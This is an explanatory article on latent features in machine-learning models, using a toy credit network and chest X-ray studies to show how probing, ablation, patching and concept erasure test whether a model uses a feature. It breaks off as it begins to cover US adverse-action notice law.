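# Latent Features in Machine-Learning Models: How a Firm Can Show Which Ones Its Model Relies On

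## What a latent feature is

A latent feature is a quantity that a machine-learning model computes between its inputs and its output. For instance, a bank's credit model may estimate an applicant's risk of default from their balances and payment record. To do so, it may compute a number that is high for people who are close to their credit limit and have also missed payments. That number can determine who gets a loan, even though nobody at the bank specified or named it.

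Lenders, insurers, employers and hospitals use models of this kind, and the people they turn down may want the reasons or have a legal right to them. A firm can know every input to its model, and every number inside it, without knowing which of these intermediate quantities a decision depended on. The firm needs a way to find out, and to show the answer to someone who has no reason to take its word. That is partly a matter of law and bank supervision, and partly one of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

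### The scorecard

The points-based scorecard, an older kind of credit model, has no latent features. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter (with text from 2007) of the US bank supervisor's manual for its examiners, describes how a developer builds a scorecard. The developer gathers past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. The developer then looks for characteristics, such as time at the present address, that separate good accounts from bad, and narrows what may be hundreds of possible characteristics to a small group. A statistical procedure assigns points to each possible answer. The lender adds up an applicant's points and gives credit to anyone at or above a cut-off score.

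A person chooses every quantity that earns points on a scorecard, and statistical analysis determines how many points each one earns. The FDIC expects banks to leave out characteristics that the law forbids them to use, such as race, and an examiner can begin to check this by reading the scorecard's list of quantities.

This openness comes with rigidity. Suppose a scorecard gives 40 points for using less than half of one's credit limit and 10 for using more, and 50 points for a clean payment record and 5 for a blemished one. Missed payments then lower any applicant's score by 45 points. They may be a much worse sign in someone who is close to the limit, but the scorecard cannot reflect that unless the developer notices the pattern and adds a combined characteristic by hand.

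### Hidden units, weights and activations

A neural network can form such a combination without anyone noticing. An input variable is a quantity the firm feeds to the network. Hidden units, which many researchers call neurons, sit between the input variables and the output. *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2021), a patent owned by the scoring company FICO, describes the standard design. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, a number that sets how strongly the input counts and in which direction. It adds up the results and a constant, the bias, then applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and a unit "fires" when its activation is above zero.

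A computer sets the network's weights automatically during training. In back-propagation, the training method described in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986), the computer compares the network's output with the right answer for a known case, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Rumelhart and colleagues observed that, as a result, the hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain."

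A small example shows why the network needs latent features. Suppose it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold can't do this. If each input alone puts the sum above a threshold of zero or more, both together put it higher still. If the threshold is negative, the sum also exceeds it when both inputs are 0. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that adding one feature, which detects when both inputs are 1, changes the problem. With h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, the correct output is x₁ + x₂ − 2h.

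That h is a latent feature in its simplest form. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a non-specialist guide to AI in financial services, defines latent features as variables or relationships that inform a model's prediction but are part of neither the input data nor the prediction. FICO's *Deep Dive* uses the term similarly, for a transformation of one input variable or an interaction of several.

### A lender's network with three hidden units

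Consider a made-up lender whose network has three input variables, which the lender scales to run from 0 to 1:

- u, the share of the applicant's credit limit in use
- d, missed payments
- m, recent address changes

It has three hidden units:

- h1 = max(0, u + d − 1)
- h2 = max(0, m − 0.2)
- h3 = max(0, u + m − 1)

The output is Risk = 0.1 + 0.5 h1 + 0.3 h2 + 0 h3, and the lender declines anyone whose risk is 0.40 or more.

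An applicant arrives with u = 0.9, d = 0.6 and m = 0.7. The forward calculation, from inputs to output, goes as follows.

| Hidden unit | What it detects | Activation for this applicant | Output weight | Added to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Heavy use of credit together with missed payments | 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| h2 | More than a low level of recent moves | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
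| h3 | Heavy use of credit together with recent moves | 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting value of 0.1, the risk comes to 0.50, and the lender declines.

The unit h1 lets the effect of missed payments depend on how much of the limit a person uses, which the scorecard could not do. For someone with no address changes who uses 0.3 of the limit, a rise in missed payments from 0 to 0.6 leaves h1 at zero, because 0.3 + 0.6 is below 1, and the risk stays at 0.10. If that person instead used 0.9 of the limit, the same rise would increase h1 from 0 to 0.5 and the risk from 0.10 to 0.35.

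Computing h1 loses some information. An applicant with u = 0.5 and d = 1.0 also has h1 = 0.5, and from that point on the network cannot distinguish the two applicants' credit histories. Zoldi and Rahman attribute the "black-box" character of latent features to the fact that many combinations of inputs lead to a similar activation.

For this applicant, h3 has a higher activation than the other two, but its output weight is zero, so it has no effect on the decision. It is still a latent feature because the network computes it.

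### Relatives with similar names

Statisticians were using the word "latent" long before neural networks became common, and they mean something different by it. In factor analysis, a researcher starts with correlated measurements, such as answers to a personality questionnaire, and assumes that a smaller number of unseen factors explain the correlations. Each measurement is modeled as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error term. The researcher takes a factor such as extraversion to exist in the person and to cause the answers. A credit analyst could likewise assume that "financial distress" is a latent variable that increases both card balances and missed payments.

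In the lender's network, the arrows run the other way, from the input variables to h1, and there is no error term. The analyst can only estimate an applicant's distress but can calculate h1 exactly. Its value is 0.5, and would be 0.5 even if financial distress did not exist. Whether h1 corresponds to anything real about the applicant is a separate, empirical question.

Engineered variables are more similar to latent features, because the arithmetic may be identical. If an analyst adds a column to the lender's data that holds max(0, u + d − 1) and labels it "stretched and late", that column is an engineered variable that equals h1 for every applicant. But a person defined it and can explain why, and it appears in the model's list of inputs. The input u is also engineered, because somebody decided to divide the balance by the limit. FinRegLab observes that quantities designed by people tend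 to be intuitive, whereas those designed by an algorithm may or may not be. Some cases fall between the two, such as principal component analysis, in which a developer chooses to replace a set of correlated columns with a few weighted sums but the procedure calculates the weights.

Recommender systems use a similar kind of feature. To predict how a viewer will rate a film, a common method gives every viewer and every film a short list of numbers, called factors, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. A viewer with factors (0.7, 0.5) and a film with factors (0.9, −0.3) yield 0.63 − 0.15 = 0.48, a mildly favourable prediction. The system infers both lists from past ratings, as Koren and Bell explain in a chapter on the technique, and nobody decides beforehand what the numbers should stand for. Some turn out to be recognisable. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix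 Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, mention depth of character development and quirkiness, along with "completely uninterpretable dimensions". In this basic form, the system learns each viewer's factors from that viewer's own ratings. The lender's network stores no such list for each applicant and applies the same formula to everyone, including new applicants.

### Units, combinations and directions

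A latent feature can also combine several hidden units, unlike the earlier ones, which each used a single unit. For example, the lender's network computes the sum 0.5 h1 + 0.3 h2, which is the total it adds to the starting risk of 0.1. For the declined applicant, this sum is 0.40.

Both cases have the same geometric description. If we treat the activations as coordinates, the applicant is the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) in a three-dimensional activation space. A weighted sum of units measures how far a point lies along an arrow in that space, which researchers call a direction. The arrow is (1, 0, 0) for h1 alone and (0.5, 0.3, 0) for the added risk. A layer of a large language model has thousands of dimensions, and a latent feature there may be a direction with a small component in nearly all of them.

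Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, provide the classic example. In some of them, adding a fixed arrow to the point for "king" gives a point close to "queen", so the arrow seems to represent gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many later findings of this kind, including directions for the sentiment of a film review and for the latitude and longitude of places. It also includes a case that shows how researchers can miss information in a model by looking for it under the wrong label. Researchers used probes, small models that read a named property out of activations, to recover the board from a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per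 cent.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) partly explains why a network might represent latent features as directions that don't line up with its individual units. In the lender's network, the function max(0, x) acts on each unit separately, which can favour features that line up with single units. Other parts of a model have no such step. One example is the residual stream of a language model, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. An engineer could rotate all its coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

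Models represent some latent features as directions, but not all. Two of the language models in the survey by Lee and colleagues place the days of the week around a circle, which makes sense because a straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

Researchers use the term "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they mean by it, including single neurons, directions, and the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned latent features. Researchers also disagree about whether a feature must make sense to people. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature must both predict a concept and causally affect it, but they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. Elhage and colleagues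 considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but decided against it because a model that predicts how proteins fold might depend on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. A definition that includes features people can't describe is also the prudent one for a lender, because a quantity that pushes applicants over the cut-off matters whether or not anyone can describe it. Requiring a clear description would exclude the cases that most need attention.

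### Superposition

A layer with a hundred units can hold more than a hundred latent features if the features share units. This arrangement is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three colours and two dimensions.

A graph can show the activation of unit A on the horizontal axis and that of unit B on the vertical axis. Activations can be negative here, as they can in a residual stream. Three arrows of equal length start from the origin, 120 degrees apart. The red arrow points right to (1, 0), the green arrow points up and left to (−0.5, 0.87), and the blue arrow points down and left to (−0.5, −0.87). A mixture of colours is represented by the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its colour's share.

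The value of one unit alone doesn't show which colors are present. If unit A is −0.5, the cause could be green, blue, or half of each. If unit B is zero, the input could be pure red, equal amounts of green and blue, or no color. Neither unit has a clear meaning of its own, although each of the three arrows does. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

A better way to measure how much of a colour is present is to multiply the point's coordinates by those of the colour's arrow and add the results. Pure red gives readings of 1 for red and −0.5 each for green and blue. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves only red. Full red and full green together give the point (0.5, 0.87), with readings of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. These readings correctly identify the two colours, but at half their true strength. Elhage and colleagues call this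 kind of disturbance interference. The method fails when all three colours are present. Full red, green and blue cancel to (0, 0), the same point as no colour, and a dark red (one third red, nothing else) shares a point with a salmon pink made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue.

Sharing is therefore useful only when few features are present at once, a condition called sparsity. If at most two of the three colours ever occur together, every point on the paper stands for exactly one mixture. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions, and varied how often the features were present. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored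 all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

More dimensions greatly improve this trade-off, because the number of arrows that fit at nearly right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of this for features that are either on or off. With d units and n features whose arrows are suitably spread out, a read-out like the one above will very probably identify exactly which features are on, as long as the expected number on at once is at most on the order of d / log n. All this concerns small or idealised networks, and researchers dispute whether the units of large models are so mixed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most have one main function, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated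 concepts at once.

### Reading the weights

Anyone can work out what the lender's network does from its sixteen weights and biases, some of which are zero. Because h3 does not affect the output, and h1 and h2 are each either active or inactive, the model reduces to four short formulas, one for each combination. When h1 and h2 are both active, as they were for the declined applicant, the risk is 0.5u + 0.5d + 0.3m − 0.46, which a loan officer could check by hand.

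Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that each neuron in a large model performs simple operations that researchers can see in full, but that they do not know why those operations produce the model's behaviour. One obstacle is the number of units. Two units that can each be firing or silent allow four patterns, each with its own formula, while a million units allow up to two to the power of a million, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Another obstacle is depth. The weights of h1 can be interpreted because they apply to named variables, u and d. A unit ten layers into a network takes a weighted sum of other units. A weight of 0.8 on unit 4,117 of the layer below cannot be interpreted until someone has worked out what unit 4,117 detects, which will be several things if the unit is polysemantic.

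According to FinRegLab, networks can become difficult to interpret once they have "more than a handful of neurons". It gives the example of a credit model whose three most important latent features all depend on total debt, number of credit cards and credit score. In such a model, it can be very hard to say how any one of those inputs affects the prediction.

Looking only at the units that matter for a particular case doesn't help enough either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep, for each word or piece of a word, to predict almost as well. Within a model family, the share falls as models get larger, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 models. But the number of neurons rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

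## What it means for a model to rely on a feature, and how to test it

As h3 shows, a network can compute a latent feature that has no effect on its output. Someone who claims that a model "relies on" a feature may therefore mean one of three things:

- The feature is present, so an analyst can recover it from the model's activations.
- The model uses it, so the output would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed as it was.
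- It decided this case, so the applicant would have received a different decision without it.

A model relies on a feature if it uses that feature, even when the feature doesn't change the decision. For instance, a feature may add a little risk to an applicant whom the lender would have declined anyway. Whether the model uses a feature and whether the feature changes a decision therefore need separate tests.

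### Testing for presence with a probe

An analyst can test whether a feature is present in a model by training a probe. The analyst runs cases in which the property is known through the model and records the activations at one layer, without changing the model's weights. A linear probe has one weight for each unit and a constant. The analyst fits these so that the weighted sum of the activations, plus the constant, predicts the property as well as possible, then scores the probe on cases not used to train it.

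The lender could label past applicants by whether u + m is above 1, the pattern h3 detects. A probe with a weight of 1 on h3 and 0 on the other units would classify every applicant correctly. But an engineer could delete h3 without changing anyone's risk.

High accuracy can mislead even about whether a property is present in the activations, because the probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it there. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes on those labels instead. A probe can get the random labels right only by memorising the label for each word.

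A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The second probe's high score on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on the random ones.

Later researchers found faults in this check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that seemed the least trustworthy of several on the control task but the most trustworthy on other comparisons.

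Even a perfect control would not show whether the model uses the property. Activations are computed from the input and can retain much of it, whether or not later layers use it. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. To find out what a model uses, an analyst has to change something inside it.

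### Testing for use by removing a feature

Ablation removes a feature and calculates the output again:

reliance = output − output with the feature set to a reference value

The simplest reference value is zero. For the declined applicant, whose risk was 0.50, the results are as follows.

| | h1 (heavy use with missed payments) | h2 (recent moves) | h3 (heavy use with recent moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
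| Can a probe recover it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk without it | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Reliance | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Decision without it | Approve | Approve | Decline |

The lender declines at a risk of 0.40 or more. The risk would be 0.35 with h1 alone and 0.25 with h2 alone, so removing either feature reverses the decision. Both were necessary for the decline and neither was sufficient, so there is no single decisive feature. Shapley values, which divide an output among its contributors, can assign each feature a share of the risk, but both features would still be necessary for the decline.

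In other cases, a single feature decides the outcome. Suppose another applicant has more missed payments, with d = 0.9, but is otherwise the same. Then h1 is 0.8 and the risk is 0.65. Without h2 the risk would still be 0.50, and without h1 it would be 0.25. Only h1 decided this case, although the network also used h2, which added 0.15 to the risk.

The result also depends on the reference value. Suppose h1 and h2 average 0.1 and 0.2 across all applicants, and the analyst sets each feature to its average instead of zero. For the first applicant, replacing h1 lowers the risk to 0.30, which still reverses the decision. Replacing h2 lowers it only to 0.41, and the lender still declines. So h2 is decisive when the applicant is compared with someone who has hardly moved, but not when compared with a typical applicant. Both comparisons are reasonable, so a firm has to state its reference value and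 should choose it before seeing the results.

### Copying a value from another case

Activation patching takes the reference value from a real case. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the case of interest and keep the output.
2. Run it on a second case and store the activation under test.
3. Run the first case again, overwrite that activation with the stored one, and let the rest of the calculation proceed.
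4. Compare the new output with the original.

Suppose the lender approved an applicant with u = 0.7, d = 0.5 and m = 0.3. This person has h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0.1, h3 = 0 and a risk of 0.23. Copying the approved applicant's h1 into the declined applicant's calculation gives a risk of 0.35, and copying h2 gives 0.38. Either change turns the decline into an approval, so the decline needed both features. The analyst can also copy the declined applicant's values into the approved applicant's calculation. Copying h1 gives 0.38 and copying h2 gives 0.35. The approval stands both times, so neither feature was enough on its own to cause a decline.

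The same procedure works on a language model. An analyst might run the model on one sentence about a king and another about a queen, then copy the activation at "queen" into the run about the king. If the model's next pronoun changes from "he" to "she", the copied activation affects how the model handles gender, at least in sentences like these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends choosing pairs that differ in one controlled respect and copying unrelated activations as a control. It treats a circuit as well supported when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on new examples.

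Patching every activation in a large model takes many runs. Attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates each effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the output at the activation's current value. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known ways this can fail, such as when the change makes a unit stop firing. The same problem occurs in the lender's network if we apply the shortcut to an input. At d = 0.6, the risk rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, so the shortcut predicts that removing all missed payments would lower the risk by 0.30. The true fall is 0.25, because h1 reaches zero at d = 0.1 and can't go lower.

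### Testing the direction that a probe finds

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, but the model may not use that direction. Patching can test whether it does. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to recover people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, an open language model. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit gave the decade. They then took two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and copied the second person's value along the probe's direction into the first person's run. If the model used that direction, its answer for the first person should have moved towards the 1980s.

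Intervening with an ordinary least-squares probe hardly changed the answers. The average squared error, measured against the second person's decade, was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, predicted birth years less accurately, but intervening with it reduced the error to 7.1.

The reason is that when directions are uncorrelated, least squares sets the weight on each to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. For example, a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with birth year gets a weight of 0.5. Another direction, with a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arises purely by chance, gets a weight of 10 and dominates the probe. The ridge penalty adds a constant to the divisor. If the constant is 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

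Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the Llama probes on the same 8,000 names, so their results overstate how well the least-squares probe reads the feature. But they found the same pattern in a toy model for which they could list every possible input, so chance in the sample cannot be the whole explanation. The ridge penalty does not remove the need for intervention either, because they chose the penalty strength that gave the best patching results.

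Two further experiments also suggest that a probe can detect information that has little effect on a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using latent features extracted by a sparse autoencoder. Only about 12 per cent of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answers were most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features aligned only with the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models encode which broader category a word belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, probes often recovered the category reasonably well, but changing the activations along the same directions had little effect on the words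 the model predicted.

### Concept vectors and concept erasure

A firm can use testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to test whether its model uses a concept that people already understand. The analyst collects examples that show the concept and random examples that don't, then trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations for the two sets at one layer. The concept vector points from the random side towards the concept side. For each case, the analyst calculates whether a small step along this vector would raise or lower the model's output. The TCAV score is the share of cases in which the output would rise. The analyst then repeats the procedure with random sets in place of the concept examples to see what scores to expect by chance.

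TCAV has the same weakness as probes, because it uses a classifier to find the arrow. In the lender's data, h2 and h3 tend to be high together because both rise with recent moves. A classifier trained to recognise "heavy use with recent moves" might therefore produce the arrow (0, 0.6, 0.8), which leans partly towards h2. A step along this arrow raises the risk at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for every applicant, so the TCAV score would be 100 per cent even though h3 has no effect on the risk. Comparison with random sets would not reveal the error, because the lean towards h2 is systematic. The score also uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny effect counts the same as a huge one.

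Concept erasure instead removes the information from the activations. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a simple version. They predicted each activation from a patient characteristic, such as sex, with a linear regression, and subtracted the prediction. For a yes-or-no characteristic, this amounts to removing the difference between the two groups' averages. They then trained a new disease classifier on what was left and measured how much worse it performed.

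Their measure was the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A more refined method, LEACE, calculates in one step how to change the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the characteristic from the data used to fit LEACE.

Both methods can leave non-linear traces. Suppose a unit's activation is always either −1 or 1 in one group, equally often, and always 0 in the other. Both groups average 0, so linear erasure removes nothing and a least-squares probe cannot tell the groups apart, but a probe that measures distance from zero separates them perfectly.

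If the analyst trains a new classifier after erasing a concept, the new classifier can make up for the lost information with other signals. A small drop in performance then shows that a model could do without the concept, but not that the firm's existing model did. To test the existing model, the analyst has to erase the concept and keep the original output weights.

### When these tests give the wrong answer

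A network may contain a backup copy of a feature. Suppose the lender's network had a fourth unit, h4, identical to h1, and a second layer that passed on whichever of the two was larger. Setting either unit to zero would leave the declined applicant's risk at 0.50, because the other would still be 0.5. Tests that remove one unit at a time would therefore miss the network's reliance on a pattern that adds 0.25 to the risk. To detect it, a firm would have to remove both units together.

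An analyst can't test the removal of every combination of features, since even 30 features have more than a billion combinations. A practical compromise is to remove features with strongly correlated activations together. When features overlap, removing them one at a time can also overstate their effects. When Kim and colleagues erased heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the loss of AUC was about 44 per cent smaller than the sum of the three separate losses.

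A second problem is that interventions can create cases that could never occur. When the analyst sets h2 to zero for the declined applicant, h3 stays at 0.6. But h2 is zero only for people with m of 0.2 or less, and their h3 can't exceed 0.2. This mismatch does no harm in the lender's network because h3 has no effect there.

Removing h2 would give a misleading result if a second layer contained the unit max(0, h3 − h2 − 0.2), with an output weight of −0.5. For real applicants, h3 never exceeds h2 by more than 0.2, so the unit outputs 0 and leaves their risk unchanged. When the analyst removes h2, the unit's output rises to 0.4, which lowers the risk by a further 0.20, to 0.15. The measured reliance on h2 is then 0.35 instead of 0.15, and more than half of it comes from a pathway that has never affected an applicant.

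In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention all push activations outside their natural range. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate a dormant pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for a way to tell genuine successes from false ones, in which an intervention succeeds through a dormant pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. Because they could switch the planted pathways off, they knew which interventions had succeeded through them. They found that checks for activations unusually far from normal ones, like the one in the software library *reward-lens* (2026), were unreliable. On sentences that called for "he"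 or "she", distance from the nearest natural activation had an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying false successes, which means that false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did.

A better check was to hold every later unit within its range in normal runs and see how much of the effect remained. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

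In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range units. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, although the check would miss abnormal combinations of in-range units. The results were worse for distributed alignment search, in which a computer searches for whatever direction gives the desired output when patched. When they barred the search from the most obvious directions in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of its successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity. A method that searches for an effect therefore needs more checking than one that tests a feature chosen in advance.

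A feature's average effect can also understate how much a model relies on it. Suppose that, among 10,000 applicants, h1 is 0.5 for 200 people and zero for the rest. Removing h1 lowers the average risk by 0.005. If h2 averages 0.2 across all applicants, removing it lowers the average risk by 0.06, twelve times as much. Yet without h1 this network could not decline anyone, because the highest possible risk would be 0.34. A feature that raises some people's risk and lowers others' can have an average effect of zero. A firm that wants to find features that are rarely active but decisive should therefore also count how many decisions each removal reverses and look at the largest individual effects.

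The reverse mistake is to assume that an average applies to a particular person. An applicant who asks why the lender declined them needs the result for their own case, while a supervisor who asks whether a model depends on recent moves needs results for the whole population, including how they vary. The firm can get both from one calculation if it keeps the individual results.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

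The difference between presence and use matters in medicine, where researchers have argued for several years about whether models that detect disease in chest X-rays also use the patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally can't do. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on datasets they had not trained on.

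Gichoya and colleagues looked for an explanation of how the networks identified race from the images and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. This is strong evidence that the images contain information about race. But these networks were trained to find race, and a network trained to find disease might not use that information.

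Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined disease models directly. They froze a trained network, replaced its final layer with a new one and trained that layer to predict race, which makes it a linear probe. On the CheXpert dataset, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.78. They then repeated the test on other networks:

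- A disease network trained only on White patients gave 0.79.
- A network trained on everyday photographs, which had never processed an X-ray, gave 0.78.
- A network with random weights gave 0.67.

The probe did as well on a network that could not have learned about race in X-rays as on the disease model. Its success therefore can't show that the disease model learned to represent race, let alone that it used race in a diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues call a positive result necessary but not sufficient evidence of use.

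They also compared error rates. At first, the model cleared 23 per cent of the Black patients in CheXpert who had something wrong, against a target of 20 per cent for all patients. After they resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease rates, the figure was 20 per cent, so the composition of the test data probably caused that gap. But the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in affected Black patients (72 per cent) than in affected White patients (78 per cent). Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak links.

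Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using a much larger set of 3,456 models. They varied the disease, the patient characteristic, the training method and the settings. Models from which a probe could better recover a characteristic tended to differ more between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models trained to identify healthy patients, and 0.71 for race in models trained to detect fluid around the lungs.

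They also tested models on data from other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer on their original data tended to be less fair on the new data. On average, fairness gaps at the new hospitals were smaller for models chosen because a probe could recover little about the patient from them than for models chosen because they had the smallest gaps on the original data.

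Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since something else about a model, such as how much detail it retains from the image, could increase both the probe's accuracy and the gap. Their better evidence is that training methods that discourage the network from encoding group membership produced the smallest gaps at new hospitals. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, likewise reduced demographic information during training and cut the average gap in error rates from 15.41 to 10.86 per cent. But different training changes many things about a network at once, so neither result isolates the effect of race.

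Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating it with their erasure method. They applied it to 24 patient characteristics, ten X-ray findings and six models, using 230,697 images from one Boston hospital. Three of the characteristics show the pattern.

| Characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | Average loss of diagnostic AUC after erasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
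| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three characteristics to recover, but it mattered most. The loss depended much more on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding than on how well a probe could recover it. Erasing race barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

These results are evidence that the models don't need race to diagnose accurately, but the models may still use it. Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers after erasure, and a non-linear probe could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. Also, the diagnostic AUC within a group depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model lowered every Black patient's disease score by the same amount, the group's AUC would not change, but more sick Black patients would fall below the cut-off and go undiagnosed. Yang and colleagues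 measured errors at a cut-off, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, combined erasure with a cut-off. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from the activations of two image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then trained new classifiers and compared how often the classifiers called sick patients in each group healthy. The gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044 with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty was too large to exclude no change, and the gap hardly changed with RAD-DINO.

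So there is fairly good evidence that some classifiers of this kind use age-related information in a way that affects who goes undiagnosed. There is overwhelming evidence that information about race is present in them, but only weak evidence so far that they use it. The erasure was also incomplete, since a non-linear probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994.

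None of these experiments tests whether race decided a particular patient's diagnosis. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, come closest. They trained an image generator to change the race or sex in a patient's X-ray while leaving everything else unchanged, then compared the diagnostic model's predictions across the versions. A statistical test then shows whether the predictions depend on race or sex across many patients. The test detected about 96 per cent of the strongly biased models, but also wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the least biased ones.

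The method depends on the generator changing all the signs of race in the image and nothing else. If it also alters signs of disease, the prediction may change for a legitimate reason. If it leaves traces of the original race, the test may miss the model's use of race. Nobody can check a generated image against a real one, because no X-ray exists of the same patient with a different race.

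## What laws and supervisors require a firm to show

A firm may have to give the reasons for a model's decision, the data behind it, the model's general logic, or evidence about its internal workings. It may owe these to an applicant, a bank examiner, a court, or another firm that uses the model. None of the main laws mentions latent features, so a firm has to know its model's latent features only if it can't meet these duties without knowing them.

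### Reasons for a declined applicant

In the United States, the main duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which puts it into effect. A lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the reasons for the denial or explain how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones.

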